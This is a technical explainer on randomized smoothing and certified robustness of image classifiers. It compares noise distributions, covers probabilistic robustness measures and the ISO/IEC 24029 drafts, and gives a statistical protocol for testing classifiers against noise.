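Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. For each image, the program works in four steps:

1. It classifies 100 copies with Gaussian noise of strength σ and notes the most frequent label.
2. It classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how often that label appears. The label may have won the first vote partly by luck, so counting the same copies again would overstate its probability.
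3. From the count, it calculates a lower bound p on the label's true probability under the noise, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, it returns the label and a certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

No change with an L2 norm below R can alter the most probable label. The general formula is R = ½σ[Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)], where q is an upper bound on the runner-up's probability. The program gives the runner-up all the remaining probability by setting q = 1 − p, which shortens the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

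Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 97,870 of the 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph as "frog". The lower bound is 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.0, and R is 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.50. An attacker could change a single value by almost 0.5, or all 3,072 values by almost 0.009, and "frog" would still be the most probable label. The noise has an L2 norm of about 14, which is much larger than that of either change.

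The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image, and an attack moves the centre of the cloud. The program measures only the share p of the original cloud that is labelled "frog", so the proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier that matches this share and loses the most "frog" votes when the cloud moves. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. After an attack of length r, it still gives "frog" a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the votes. In the example, "frog" keeps at least 66% of the votes after an attack of length 0.4 and at least 50% after one of length 0.5.

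In the linear formula, R equals the distance to the nearest error, but here the flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the class probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger L2 radius. Their formula is still in use, for example in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026).

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p stays slightly below 1 and R cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds in the 2019 experiments, while a vote over 100 copies without a radius took 0.15 seconds. The program also has up to a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops guarantees without random sampling, argues that even this error rate is too high for security-critical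 uses. An attacker who stays within the radius can still push the top label's probability close to one half, so that the program often abstains.

### Why the distribution determines what the guarantee covers

The guarantee depends on how much the shifted cloud of noisy copies overlaps the original one. A Gaussian cloud with equal noise in every pixel is round, so the overlap depends only on the L2 length of the shift. Uniform noise between −a and a fills a cube with sides of length 2a, and moving the cube by r along one side puts a fraction r/(2a) of it outside the original. For small shifts in several directions, these fractions roughly add up, so the overlap depends on the L1 norm of the shift, which is the sum of the absolute changes.

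*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) lists radius formulas for many distributions. The certified L1 radius is 2a(p − ½) for uniform noise, σΦ⁻¹(p) for Gaussian noise and −b ln(2(1 − p)) for Laplace noise. The table applies these formulas at a noise strength of 0.25.

| Probability of the top label | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
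| 90% | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 97.7% | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 99.9% | 0.43 | 0.77 | 1.10 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the top label has a modest majority of the votes, and Laplace noise does when it has nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues proved a more general result about distributions whose contours enclose equal volumes. When an image's top label has barely more than half the votes, cube-shaped contours give the largest L1 radius and round contours give the largest L2 radius.

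Uniform noise is almost useless for certifying L2 changes. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that the certified L2 radius for uniform noise is always below 2a/√d. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a strength of 0.25, this limit is 0.016, compared with 0.50 for Gaussian noise in the frog example. The limit is low because the cube has a sharp edge. If an attack raises every value by only 0.001, 97% of the noisy copies contain at least one value that the original noise could not have produced. The guarantee has to hold for every possible classifier, including one that gives all of these copies a different label, although an ordinary network is unlikely to do so.

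Many attacks limit the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single value. The Gaussian radius for such changes is R/√d, which is 0.009 in the frog example, or about two of 255 brightness levels. Yang and colleagues proved that, for large pictures, no noise distribution can improve on this radius by more than a constant factor if the program uses only the label probabilities.

### Uniform noise and convolutional layers

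To compare distributions, Yang and colleagues trained a separate Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, for each noise distribution and strength. They calculated certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least a given certified radius. The table shows the best result over all strengths for CIFAR-10.

| L1 radius | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
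| 0.5 | 61% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 59% |
| 2.0 | 16% | 43% |
| 4.0 | 3% | 18% |

Uniform noise also clearly beat Gaussian noise. For L2 changes, none of several other distributions with round contours did better than the Gaussian.

The radius formulas explain only part of the advantage of uniform noise. Yang and colleagues attribute more of it to the networks, which labelled images correctly more often under uniform noise than under the other two distributions at equal strength. But a fully connected network, where every unit in the first layer receives every pixel, was equally accurate under all three. Accuracy differed in AlexNet, which has convolutional layers, and the gap was larger in the Wide ResNet.

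They investigated the gap by rotating either the images or the noise. Each rotation moves a point whose coordinates are the 3,072 values, so each new value is a weighted mixture of the old ones. The gap between the distributions shrank when they rotated the images and added ordinary noise, and it disappeared when they rotated only the noise.

The second result makes sense because a typical rotation turns each noise value into a sum of thousands of small independent terms. By the central limit theorem, the noise at each pixel is almost Gaussian, whatever its original distribution. The advantage of uniform noise therefore depends on how the changes to individual pixels are distributed. The first result suggests that part of the advantage also depends on the spatial structure of the images, which convolutional layers use and the rotation destroys.

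Uniform noise may be easier to remove from smooth areas, which could explain part of the gap, but the experiment did not test this. Suppose 25 neighbouring pixels have the same true brightness. Averaging their noisy values gives a typical error of 0.2σ under any of these distributions. Under uniform noise, the midpoint between the highest and lowest values has a typical error of 0.09σ, while under Gaussian noise no unbiased estimate is more accurate than the average. Convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods, could learn to use these extremes. This would not explain the part of the gap that remained after the images were scrambled.

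### Evidence that variance matters more

Kumar and colleagues found much less difference between distributions. They drew noise with a density proportional to exp(−(|n|/b)^q), where q controls the shape. Laplace noise has q = 1, Gaussian noise has q = 2, and very large values of q give almost uniform noise. For each shape and strength, they trained a ResNet-110 convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They then measured how often the top label stayed the same under noise for the image with the median certified robustness. At a fixed variance, the shape had almost no effect on this frequency.

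In *UniCR*, Hong, Wang and Hong (2022) developed a program that estimates a certified radius for any continuous noise distribution. They compared many distributions with a variance of 1 at fixed probabilities of the top label. The radii were very close, with Gaussian noise giving the largest for most probabilities. Only Cauchy noise, which is extremely heavy-tailed, stood out, but it has no finite variance, so it cannot have had the same variance as the others.

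This calculation involves no images, so it doesn't show how often a network's labels stay the same under each kind of noise. Hong and colleagues tested that separately by training fully connected networks on handwritten digits with noise from the same family that Kumar and colleagues used. They scored each noise shape by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, using the best noise strength at each radius.

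| Shape | Score for L1 changes | Score for L2 changes |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.75 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| q = 1 (Laplace) | 2.74 | 1.60 |
| q = 2 (Gaussian) | 2.26 | 2.20 |
| q = 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.21 |
| q = 5 | 1.89 | 1.73 |

For L1 changes, heavy-tailed noise did best and flatter noise did worst, the reverse of the order on CIFAR-10. This may be because digits are easy to classify, so the top label usually wins almost every vote, and the radius formulas give larger radii for heavy-tailed noise in that case. A fully connected network also lacks the convolutional layers that seem to favour uniform noise.

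For L2 changes, the lead of q = 2.25 over Gaussian noise is too small to mean much. The program finds each radius by searching for the smallest change that could alter the label. If the search misses that change, the radius is too large, so these radii are approximations, not strict guarantees.

The radius comparison in UniCR does not conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues or Kumar and colleagues, because it fixed the top label's probability and they did not. Those two studies are harder to reconcile with each other. Both retrained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with noise of equal variance, but only Yang and colleagues found that the distribution affected how well the networks performed under the noise.

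The two studies may differ because Yang and colleagues measured accuracy over many images, while Kumar and colleagues looked at one median image for each network. Kumar and colleagues also have no result for that image at a noise strength of 1.0, because the smoothed classifier could no longer certify it, while Yang and colleagues used strengths up to 1.5, and up to 3.5 for cube-shaped noise. If the distribution matters mostly for difficult images or strong noise, both findings could be right. But the claim that only variance matters is probably too general, since the networks' accuracy changed in the rotation experiment and the variance did not. Measuring the top label's probability for every test image, with both networks and the same noise, would show whether the studies really disagree.

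### The cost on clean images

A smoothed classifier can label an unaltered image differently from the original network. If the network labels a clean photograph "frog" but labels 60% of its noisy copies "cat", the smoothed label is "cat". At a noise strength of 0.25, the program could certify this wrong label with a radius of about 0.06, because the guarantee covers only the label's stability.

Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 classifiers labelled 67% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% correctly. Accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of labels that change, so the smoothed classifier at σ = 1.0 gave a different label than the ordinary one, or none, for at least roughly a third of the photographs.

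These networks had trained on noisy images, and the losses are much greater without such training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5. In those results, training with the noise raised certified accuracy from 12.8% to 60.4% for Laplace noise and from 10.2% to 69.8% for uniform noise, where guessing would give 10%. It also matters whether the training noise matches the test noise, as in the experiments on training with one noise and testing with another. At a strength of 0.5, Yang and colleagues found that each network was most accurate under the noise it had trained on.

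Another option is to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The guarantee still holds because it applies to any classifier, and the denoiser counts as the classifier's first step. Clipping the noisy values preserves the guarantee for the same reason.

### Noise that varies by pixel

Weaker noise on the region a classifier relies on should help the correct label win the vote. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, extended the guarantee to noise with a different strength σᵢ at each pixel. With Gaussian noise, it covers every change δ for which

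√Σ(δᵢ/σᵢ)² < Φ⁻¹(p).

Suppose the noise has strength 0.1 on the object and 0.5 on the background, and p is again 97.7%. The guarantee then covers changes to the background alone with an L2 norm of up to 1.0, but changes to the object alone only up to 0.2. The ordinary L2 radius has to hold for changes anywhere, so it is 0.2. Noise of strength 0.1 everywhere would give the same radius for the same p, and p would probably be higher because the background would be clearer. As with pixel deflection, adding less noise to the region the classifier relies on leaves the image least protected where an attack is likely to do the most harm.

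Experiments by Hong and colleagues fit this reasoning. They tried fixed patterns with weak noise in the centre of the picture and strong noise at the edges. At a given L2 radius, the patterns raised certified accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits and lowered it on CIFAR-10. The patterns did better on a measure based on the volume of all the changes that the guarantee covers, but a guarantee that covers a large volume can still protect poorly against changes in some directions.

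The best results came from a small network that sets the average and strength of the noise at every pixel from each clean image. This method reached 68% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 2.0, compared with 27% for the best earlier method in the comparison. But the calculation assumes that the noise settings for the clean image also apply to every altered copy. In use, the program receives only the altered image and would compute new settings from it.

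In an extreme case, the small network could recognize the frog in the clean image and add a strong "frog" pattern to every noisy copy. The vote would then be almost unanimous and the calculated radius very large, yet an attacker would only have to fool the small network. A guarantee fails if the program draws noise that differs from the noise assumed in the calculation. Using the same patterns for every image avoids this problem.

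### Noise that varies by image

The best noise strength also differs between images. Strong noise can certify large radii, which weak noise cannot, but it preserves fewer correct labels. Sun, Mao and Vechev proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that a program can choose the strength separately for each image if the choice stays the same for every altered image within the certified radius.

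One method uses randomized smoothing twice. First, a network picks a noise strength for each of many noisy copies of the input, and a majority vote determines the strength and a certified radius for that choice. A second vote, using the chosen strength, determines the label and another radius. The final guarantee uses the smaller radius, and the error probabilities of the two votes add up. The method took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

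The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes, with 10,000 copies per vote. All four versions use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before the classifier. Accuracy at radius 0 is the share of clean images they label correctly without abstaining.

| Noise strength | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
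| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 19.5% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Choosing the noise strength for each image gives some protection at every radius, but a fixed strength of 0.5 did better at the first three radii, including on clean images, even though Sun and colleagues had adapted the classifier to the chosen strengths and the fixed-strength versions used a standard one. The adaptive method did better only at the largest radius in the table, which a strength of 0.5 cannot certify with 10,000 copies.

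The results on ImageNet were similar. At a radius of 1.0, the adaptive method certified 48.0% of the photographs, an earlier method that also varies the noise strength certified 41.0%, and a fixed strength of 0.5 certified 52.4%. At a radius of 2.0, the adaptive method certified 17.0%, while a fixed strength of 1.0 certified 24.0%. A designer who knows which radius matters may therefore do better with a fixed strength chosen for that radius.

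## How to choose the noise for a robustness test

A robustness test is meant to show how a classifier behaves under noise that a camera, a transmission fault or an attacker produces. The tester therefore has less freedom in choosing the noise than the designer of a smoothed classifier, who can pick whatever noise suits the robustness guarantee.

### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

Both kinds of robustness depend on a budget B, the set of changes the test allows, such as all changes of at most 0.1 to each pixel value. Let h(x) be the label a classifier gives image x, and let y be the correct label.

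- Worst-case robustness is 1 if h(x + ε) = y for every change ε in B, and 0 otherwise.
- Probabilistic robustness is the probability that h(x + ε) = y when ε comes from a stated distribution ω, which produces only changes in B.

If a classifier labels the clean image correctly, its probabilistic robustness on that image is one minus the flip rate. The classifier's overall score is the average over many images.

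Suppose a classifier's label depends on a single pixel and becomes wrong if noise lowers that pixel by more than 0.08. The budget allows changes of up to 0.1. The table gives the classifier's probabilistic robustness under four distributions within this budget.

| Noise on the pixel | Noise strength | Probabilistic robustness |
|---|---|---|
| −0.058 or +0.058, equally likely | 0.058 | 100% |
| Uniform between −0.1 and +0.1 | 0.058 | 90% |
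| −0.1 or +0.1 with probability 1/6 each, otherwise 0 | 0.058 | 83% |
| −0.1 or +0.1, equally likely | 0.1 | 50% |

The worst-case robustness is 0, because lowering the pixel by 0.1 causes an error. Three of the distributions have the same strength as well as the same budget, so their scores differ only because of their shape. If the classifier were linear and spread its weight evenly over thousands of pixels, these three would give almost the same score.

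### The least favourable distribution

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier work on probabilistic robustness for assuming that the tester knows the noise distribution. Researchers usually use Gaussian or uniform noise as an example and expect testers to find a realistic distribution for each application. Wang and colleagues argue that testers often cannot do this, and that the wrong distribution can make a classifier seem safer than it is.

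Their measure, non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR), uses a set P of allowed distributions instead of a single one. It is the lowest probabilistic robustness that any distribution in the set gives:

NPPR(x, y) = inf P(h(x + ε) = y), over all ω in P, with ε drawn from ω.

If P contains the four distributions in the table, the NPPR is 50%. In general,

worst-case robustness ≤ NPPR ≤ probabilistic robustness under any fixed distribution in P.

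The first inequality holds because an image's worst-case robustness is either 1 or 0. If it is 1, no allowed change causes an error, so every distribution scores 1. If it is 0, no distribution can score lower. The second inequality holds because the lowest score in a set cannot exceed any other score in it.

### Why the set of distributions needs limits

If P contains every possible distribution within the budget, the search becomes an ordinary attack, because one of those distributions always produces the same harmful change, such as lowering the pixel in the example by 0.1. Wang and colleagues prove that NPPR then equals worst-case robustness. If the same distribution must be used for all images, the search finds a universal perturbation, a single change that causes errors on as many images as possible.

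Noise can usually still reach the worst case when only continuous distributions are allowed. Wang and colleagues show that this restriction keeps NPPR above the worst case if the harmful changes are isolated points with no volume. But a network's scores normally vary continuously with the image, so changes very similar to a harmful one are usually harmful too. Noise spread over a small region of harmful changes is continuous and causes an error every time. In the example, uniform noise between −0.1 and −0.08 does this.

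The tester therefore has to choose limits that fit the source of the noise. One possible limit is that the noise must be symmetric around zero, in which case the classifier in the example cannot score below 50%. Others are a minimum spread, a maximum correlation between neighbouring pixels, or a rule that the noise cannot depend on the image.

### Estimating NPPR with a Gaussian mixture

No program can search through all distributions, so Wang and colleagues search among Gaussian mixtures, which combine several Gaussian distributions. Their program works in four steps:

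1. A small network reads features of the image and sets the weights, means and covariances of 3, 7 or 12 Gaussian distributions.
2. The program picks one of these distributions according to the weights and draws a short list of numbers from it, usually 128 or 256.
3. It enlarges the list into a smooth pattern the size of the image and limits every value to the budget.
4. It adds the pattern to the image and adjusts the small network to reduce the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. The classifier under test stays the same.

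After 50 passes through the training images, the program draws new noise for the test images and counts how often the label stays correct. It uses only images that the classifier labels correctly without noise. In other versions, the noise depends only on the correct label, on both the label and the image, or on neither.

The resulting estimate tends to be too high, because mixtures are only some of the allowed distributions and the program may not find the worst mixture. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from using only mixtures, based on how closely mixtures can approximate the other distributions in P. This limit does not include the error from failing to find the worst mixture.

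### Results on three image collections

The table compares the learned noise with uniform noise at a budget of 16/255, or 0.063, per pixel value. The mixture had seven components and depended on both the image and its label. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, learned | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, learned | CIFAR-100, uniform | Tiny ImageNet, learned | Tiny ImageNet, uniform |
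|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 58.7% | 91.5% | 53.2% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.8% | 94.9% | 58.9% | 86.8% | 64.5% | 95.2% |
| VGG-16 | 74.5% | 93.4% | 52.1% | 83.5% | 59.0% | 95.7% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.3% | 96.3% | 58.9% | 88.2% | 59.9% | 96.2% |

Scores were about 2 to 8 points lower under Gaussian and Laplace noise than under uniform noise. AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, left at most 0.02% of the labels correct. The scores therefore followed the predicted order for every network.

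The choice of noise also changed which network seemed most robust. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 came first under uniform noise but third under the learned noise, while ResNet-50 moved from third to first. Part of ResNet-50's lead may come from a weaker search for noise against it. When the program used ResNet-18's features to design the noise for both networks, the lead shrank from 10.5 points to 3.9.

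The learned noise may also have been stronger than the uniform noise. Uniform noise with this budget has a strength of 0.036, while the learned noise could push every value close to the limit and reach almost 0.063. The learned noise was also smooth, so neighbouring pixels changed together, which can do more damage than independent changes. The comparison does not separate these effects from the effect of the distribution's shape.

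Some of the other results show that the search did not find the lowest score. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven components, the estimates were:

| What the noise could depend on | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.3% |
| The correct label | 64.9% |
| The image | 84.2% |
| Both | 76.3% |

Noise that can depend on the image should lower the score at least as much as noise that cannot, because the program could ignore the image. The true minimum for noise that depends on both the image and the label must therefore be at most about 64.9%, over 11 points below the estimate. When Wang and colleagues skipped the enlargement step and designed label-dependent noise directly for every pixel, the score fell to 36.9%. They left this version out of the main experiments because training was unstable and required a lot of computation.

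More training also lowered the score for a mixture of three distributions, from 39% after 100 passes to 25% after 500 on a small sample of CIFAR-10 images. The scores in the main table are stricter than those for uniform noise, but they are not guaranteed minimums.

Scores under learned noise don't predict performance under ordinary camera noise. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 scored 76% under the learned noise, lower than its 87% under a weak one-step attack. Based on the reported training times, a 50-pass search for the noise takes about an hour for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and nearly 14 hours for VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet.

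The budget matters as much as the set of distributions. Mild motion blur gave a lower score than the learned noise for seven of the twelve combinations of network and dataset. This is consistent with the theory, because blur can change a pixel by far more than the budget of 16/255. Salt-and-pepper noise also exceeds this budget, and its mildest level lowered scores on Tiny ImageNet to between 71% and 73%.

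### Noise training and adversarial training

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on 229 networks, covering seven datasets and ten network designs. The methods include standard training, training with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise, training that concentrates on the most harmful noise draws, and six kinds of adversarial training. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test budget of 0.08. The last three columns count only images that the network labelled correctly without noise.

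| Training | Clean accuracy | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 76.2% | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 90.9% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 96.2% | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| Laplace noise | 93.6% | 96.3% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.8% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 96.6% |

Adversarial training usually gave the highest probabilistic robustness, even though it is designed to resist attacks. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve robustness to noise. Training with noise did have some advantages, including higher accuracy on clean images and a smaller gap between results on training and test images. In this experiment, training with uniform noise took 3 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for adversarial training.

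The advantage of adversarial training partly depends on excluding images that the network mislabels without noise. Multiplying clean accuracy by robustness gives the share of all images that the network labels correctly both with and without noise. Under uniform noise with a budget of 0.08, this share is about 90% for the network trained on Gaussian noise and 82% for the adversarially trained one. Under Gaussian noise with a budget of 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better, with 77% compared to 66%.

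Differences in strength could explain why the scores were lower under Gaussian and Laplace noise than under uniform noise. Suppose the program set the Gaussian σ and the Laplace b equal to the budget, then clipped any larger change to the budget. At a budget of 0.08, the strength would be 0.057 for Gaussian noise and 0.058 for Laplace noise. Uniform noise reaches 0.058 at a budget of 0.1. The standard network scored 61.7% there, close to its scores in the table of 61.9% under Gaussian noise and 61.0% under Laplace noise. The network trained on uniform noise also had similar scores, with 82.3% under uniform noise, 82.5% under Gaussian and 81.9% under Laplace.

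If these settings are right, the three noises did almost equal damage at equal strength. We can learn little from this about heavy-tailed noise, though, because limiting every change to the budget removes the tails. A tester concerned about rare, large changes to single pixels needs a budget that allows them.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks testers to state

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, an overview, has an annex on data perturbation (ISO/IEC, 2021). In Part 2, on formal methods, ISO/IEC (2023) explains that statistics can demonstrate that a network maintains its performance, but only formal analysis can prove it.

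Part 3, which covers statistical tests, is the most relevant to noise. ISO/IEC (2025) released it as a draft, and voting closed in April 2026. The draft recommends that testers describe the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations they expect and justify that description. It requires them to set a pass threshold before the test, explain their choice, and test perturbations both separately and in meaningful combinations. One example puts images with Gaussian noise and images with uniform noise in separate parts of the test set.

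The draft does not prescribe a noise distribution, a measure of strength or a number of draws. Two testers could both report "Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2" when one measured σ before clipping and the other after. The draft does require testers to document any algorithm they use to alter the data, so they could record these settings in that documentation.

### A test protocol

To find out how well a traffic-sign classifier copes with noise from its camera, a tester can photograph a still scene many times and subtract the average picture from each photograph, which leaves the noise. It is best to measure the noise after the camera's own processing and compression, since both can change the noise distribution and make neighbouring pixels vary together.

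The tester can then use the measurements to choose which distributions to test. If the noise strength is 0.04 at a brightness of 0.5 and 0.02 at a brightness of 0.125, the variance is proportional to brightness, as in shot noise with c = 0.5/0.04², or about 310. If a few pixels also turn black or white, the tester should add salt-and-pepper noise. Alternatively, the tester can add the recorded noise to the test images, which avoids choosing a formula. If the concern is an attacker who can only make random changes of limited size, the tester should base the distributions on that limit instead of the camera measurements.

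Next, the tester runs the candidates at the strengths measured on the camera to estimate performance in use. To find out whether the distribution itself matters, the tester then runs them again at equal strength. For every image, the program adjusts each noise until its root-mean-square change after clipping reaches the same target. A target of 0.1 requires Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 or specks on 4% of the pixels for a mid-grey picture, and σ = 0.14 or specks on 2% for a black one. The tester should also report the average change in brightness and the largest change to a pixel, which can still differ between noises.

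Both runs should cover a range of strengths, for example from 0.01 to 0.2. Heavy-tailed noise can cause more flips than Gaussian noise when the noise is weak and fewer when it is strong, so a test at one strength could be misleading. The ISO/IEC draft gives noise of increasing magnitude as an example of a stability test.

The test report should give the flip rate for each image under each noise distribution. An average flip rate of 1% could mean that every image's label changes in 1% of draws, or that the label changes in every draw for 1% of the images and never for the rest. The tester should also record the new labels and whether each original label was correct.

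If the test includes attacks, each adversarial perturbation needs a random control. One control gives every pixel change a random sign but keeps its size and location. Another shuffles the changes among the pixels but keeps their values. Clipping can change a control's strength, so the program has to check it again afterward. If the attack flips the label and the controls almost never do, the size of the perturbation alone cannot explain the flip.

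The tester should also save the random seeds and attribution maps so that shifts in the maps can be compared later. The maps should be computed for the clean image's label, on a similar number of flipped and unflipped copies of each image. The ISO/IEC draft warns that such an analysis is valid for only one input at a time and is hard to generalize.

### How many draws to use

If noise flips an image's label with probability p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

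p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

No flips in 1,000 draws means the flip rate is at most about 0.3%. The limit is 3% for 100 draws and 0.03% for 10,000. Five flips in 1,000 draws give a measured rate of 0.5% but an upper limit of about 1.05%.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 draws per image, which is enough for an average over thousands of images but not for strict claims about individual images. They also reported the share of images with at least 99% robustness, which means at most one flip in 100 draws. An image with a true flip rate of 2% would pass this check about 40% of the time.

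The limit applies to one image at a time. If 10,000 images each have a flip rate of 0.3%, about 500 of them will show no flips in 1,000 draws by chance. To be 95% confident that every image without a flip has a rate below 0.3%, the tester needs about 4,100 draws per image. Testing 1,000 random images with one draw each gives a limit only on the average flip rate across images.

Comparing two distributions also takes many draws. If their flip rates for an image are 1.0% and 1.5%, the difference after 1,000 draws of each has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, as large as the difference. With 10,000 draws, the standard error falls to 0.16 points. For very rare flips, the ISO/IEC draft mentions multi-level splitting, which estimates a small probability by breaking it into a series of larger ones.

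### Why passing a noise test is no evidence of resistance to attack

If random noise causes an error, an attacker with the same budget can cause it by adding the same noise. But random noise may not cause an error that an attacker can, because random draws rarely produce the changes that an attack finds.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, uniform noise left most correct labels unchanged, but AutoAttack with the same budget changed almost all of them. Training with noise can improve robustness to noise without helping against attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' results, training ResNet-18 with uniform noise raised its robustness to such noise from 97.6% to 99.1% at a budget of about 0.03, but its accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 0.0%. An adversarially trained network had similar robustness to the noise, at 99.6%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.3%.

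Taking more draws would not, in practice, show that the decision boundary is beyond an attack's reach. Suppose Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 causes no flips in 1,000 draws on a CIFAR-10 image, which implies a flip rate of at most 0.3%. If the boundary is flat, it is then at least 0.27 away in the L2 norm. But an attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves the image 1.74. If the boundary were that far away, the noise would flip the label less than once in 10⁶⁷ draws, which is too rare to confirm by sampling.

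The guarantee from randomized smoothing does not cover the original network's label for a single image. To assess that label's robustness, the tester needs a formal proof or at least a test with strong adaptive attacks. The ISO/IEC draft likewise treats adversarial robustness as a separate measurement, based on the error rate under perturbations of a fixed maximum size.
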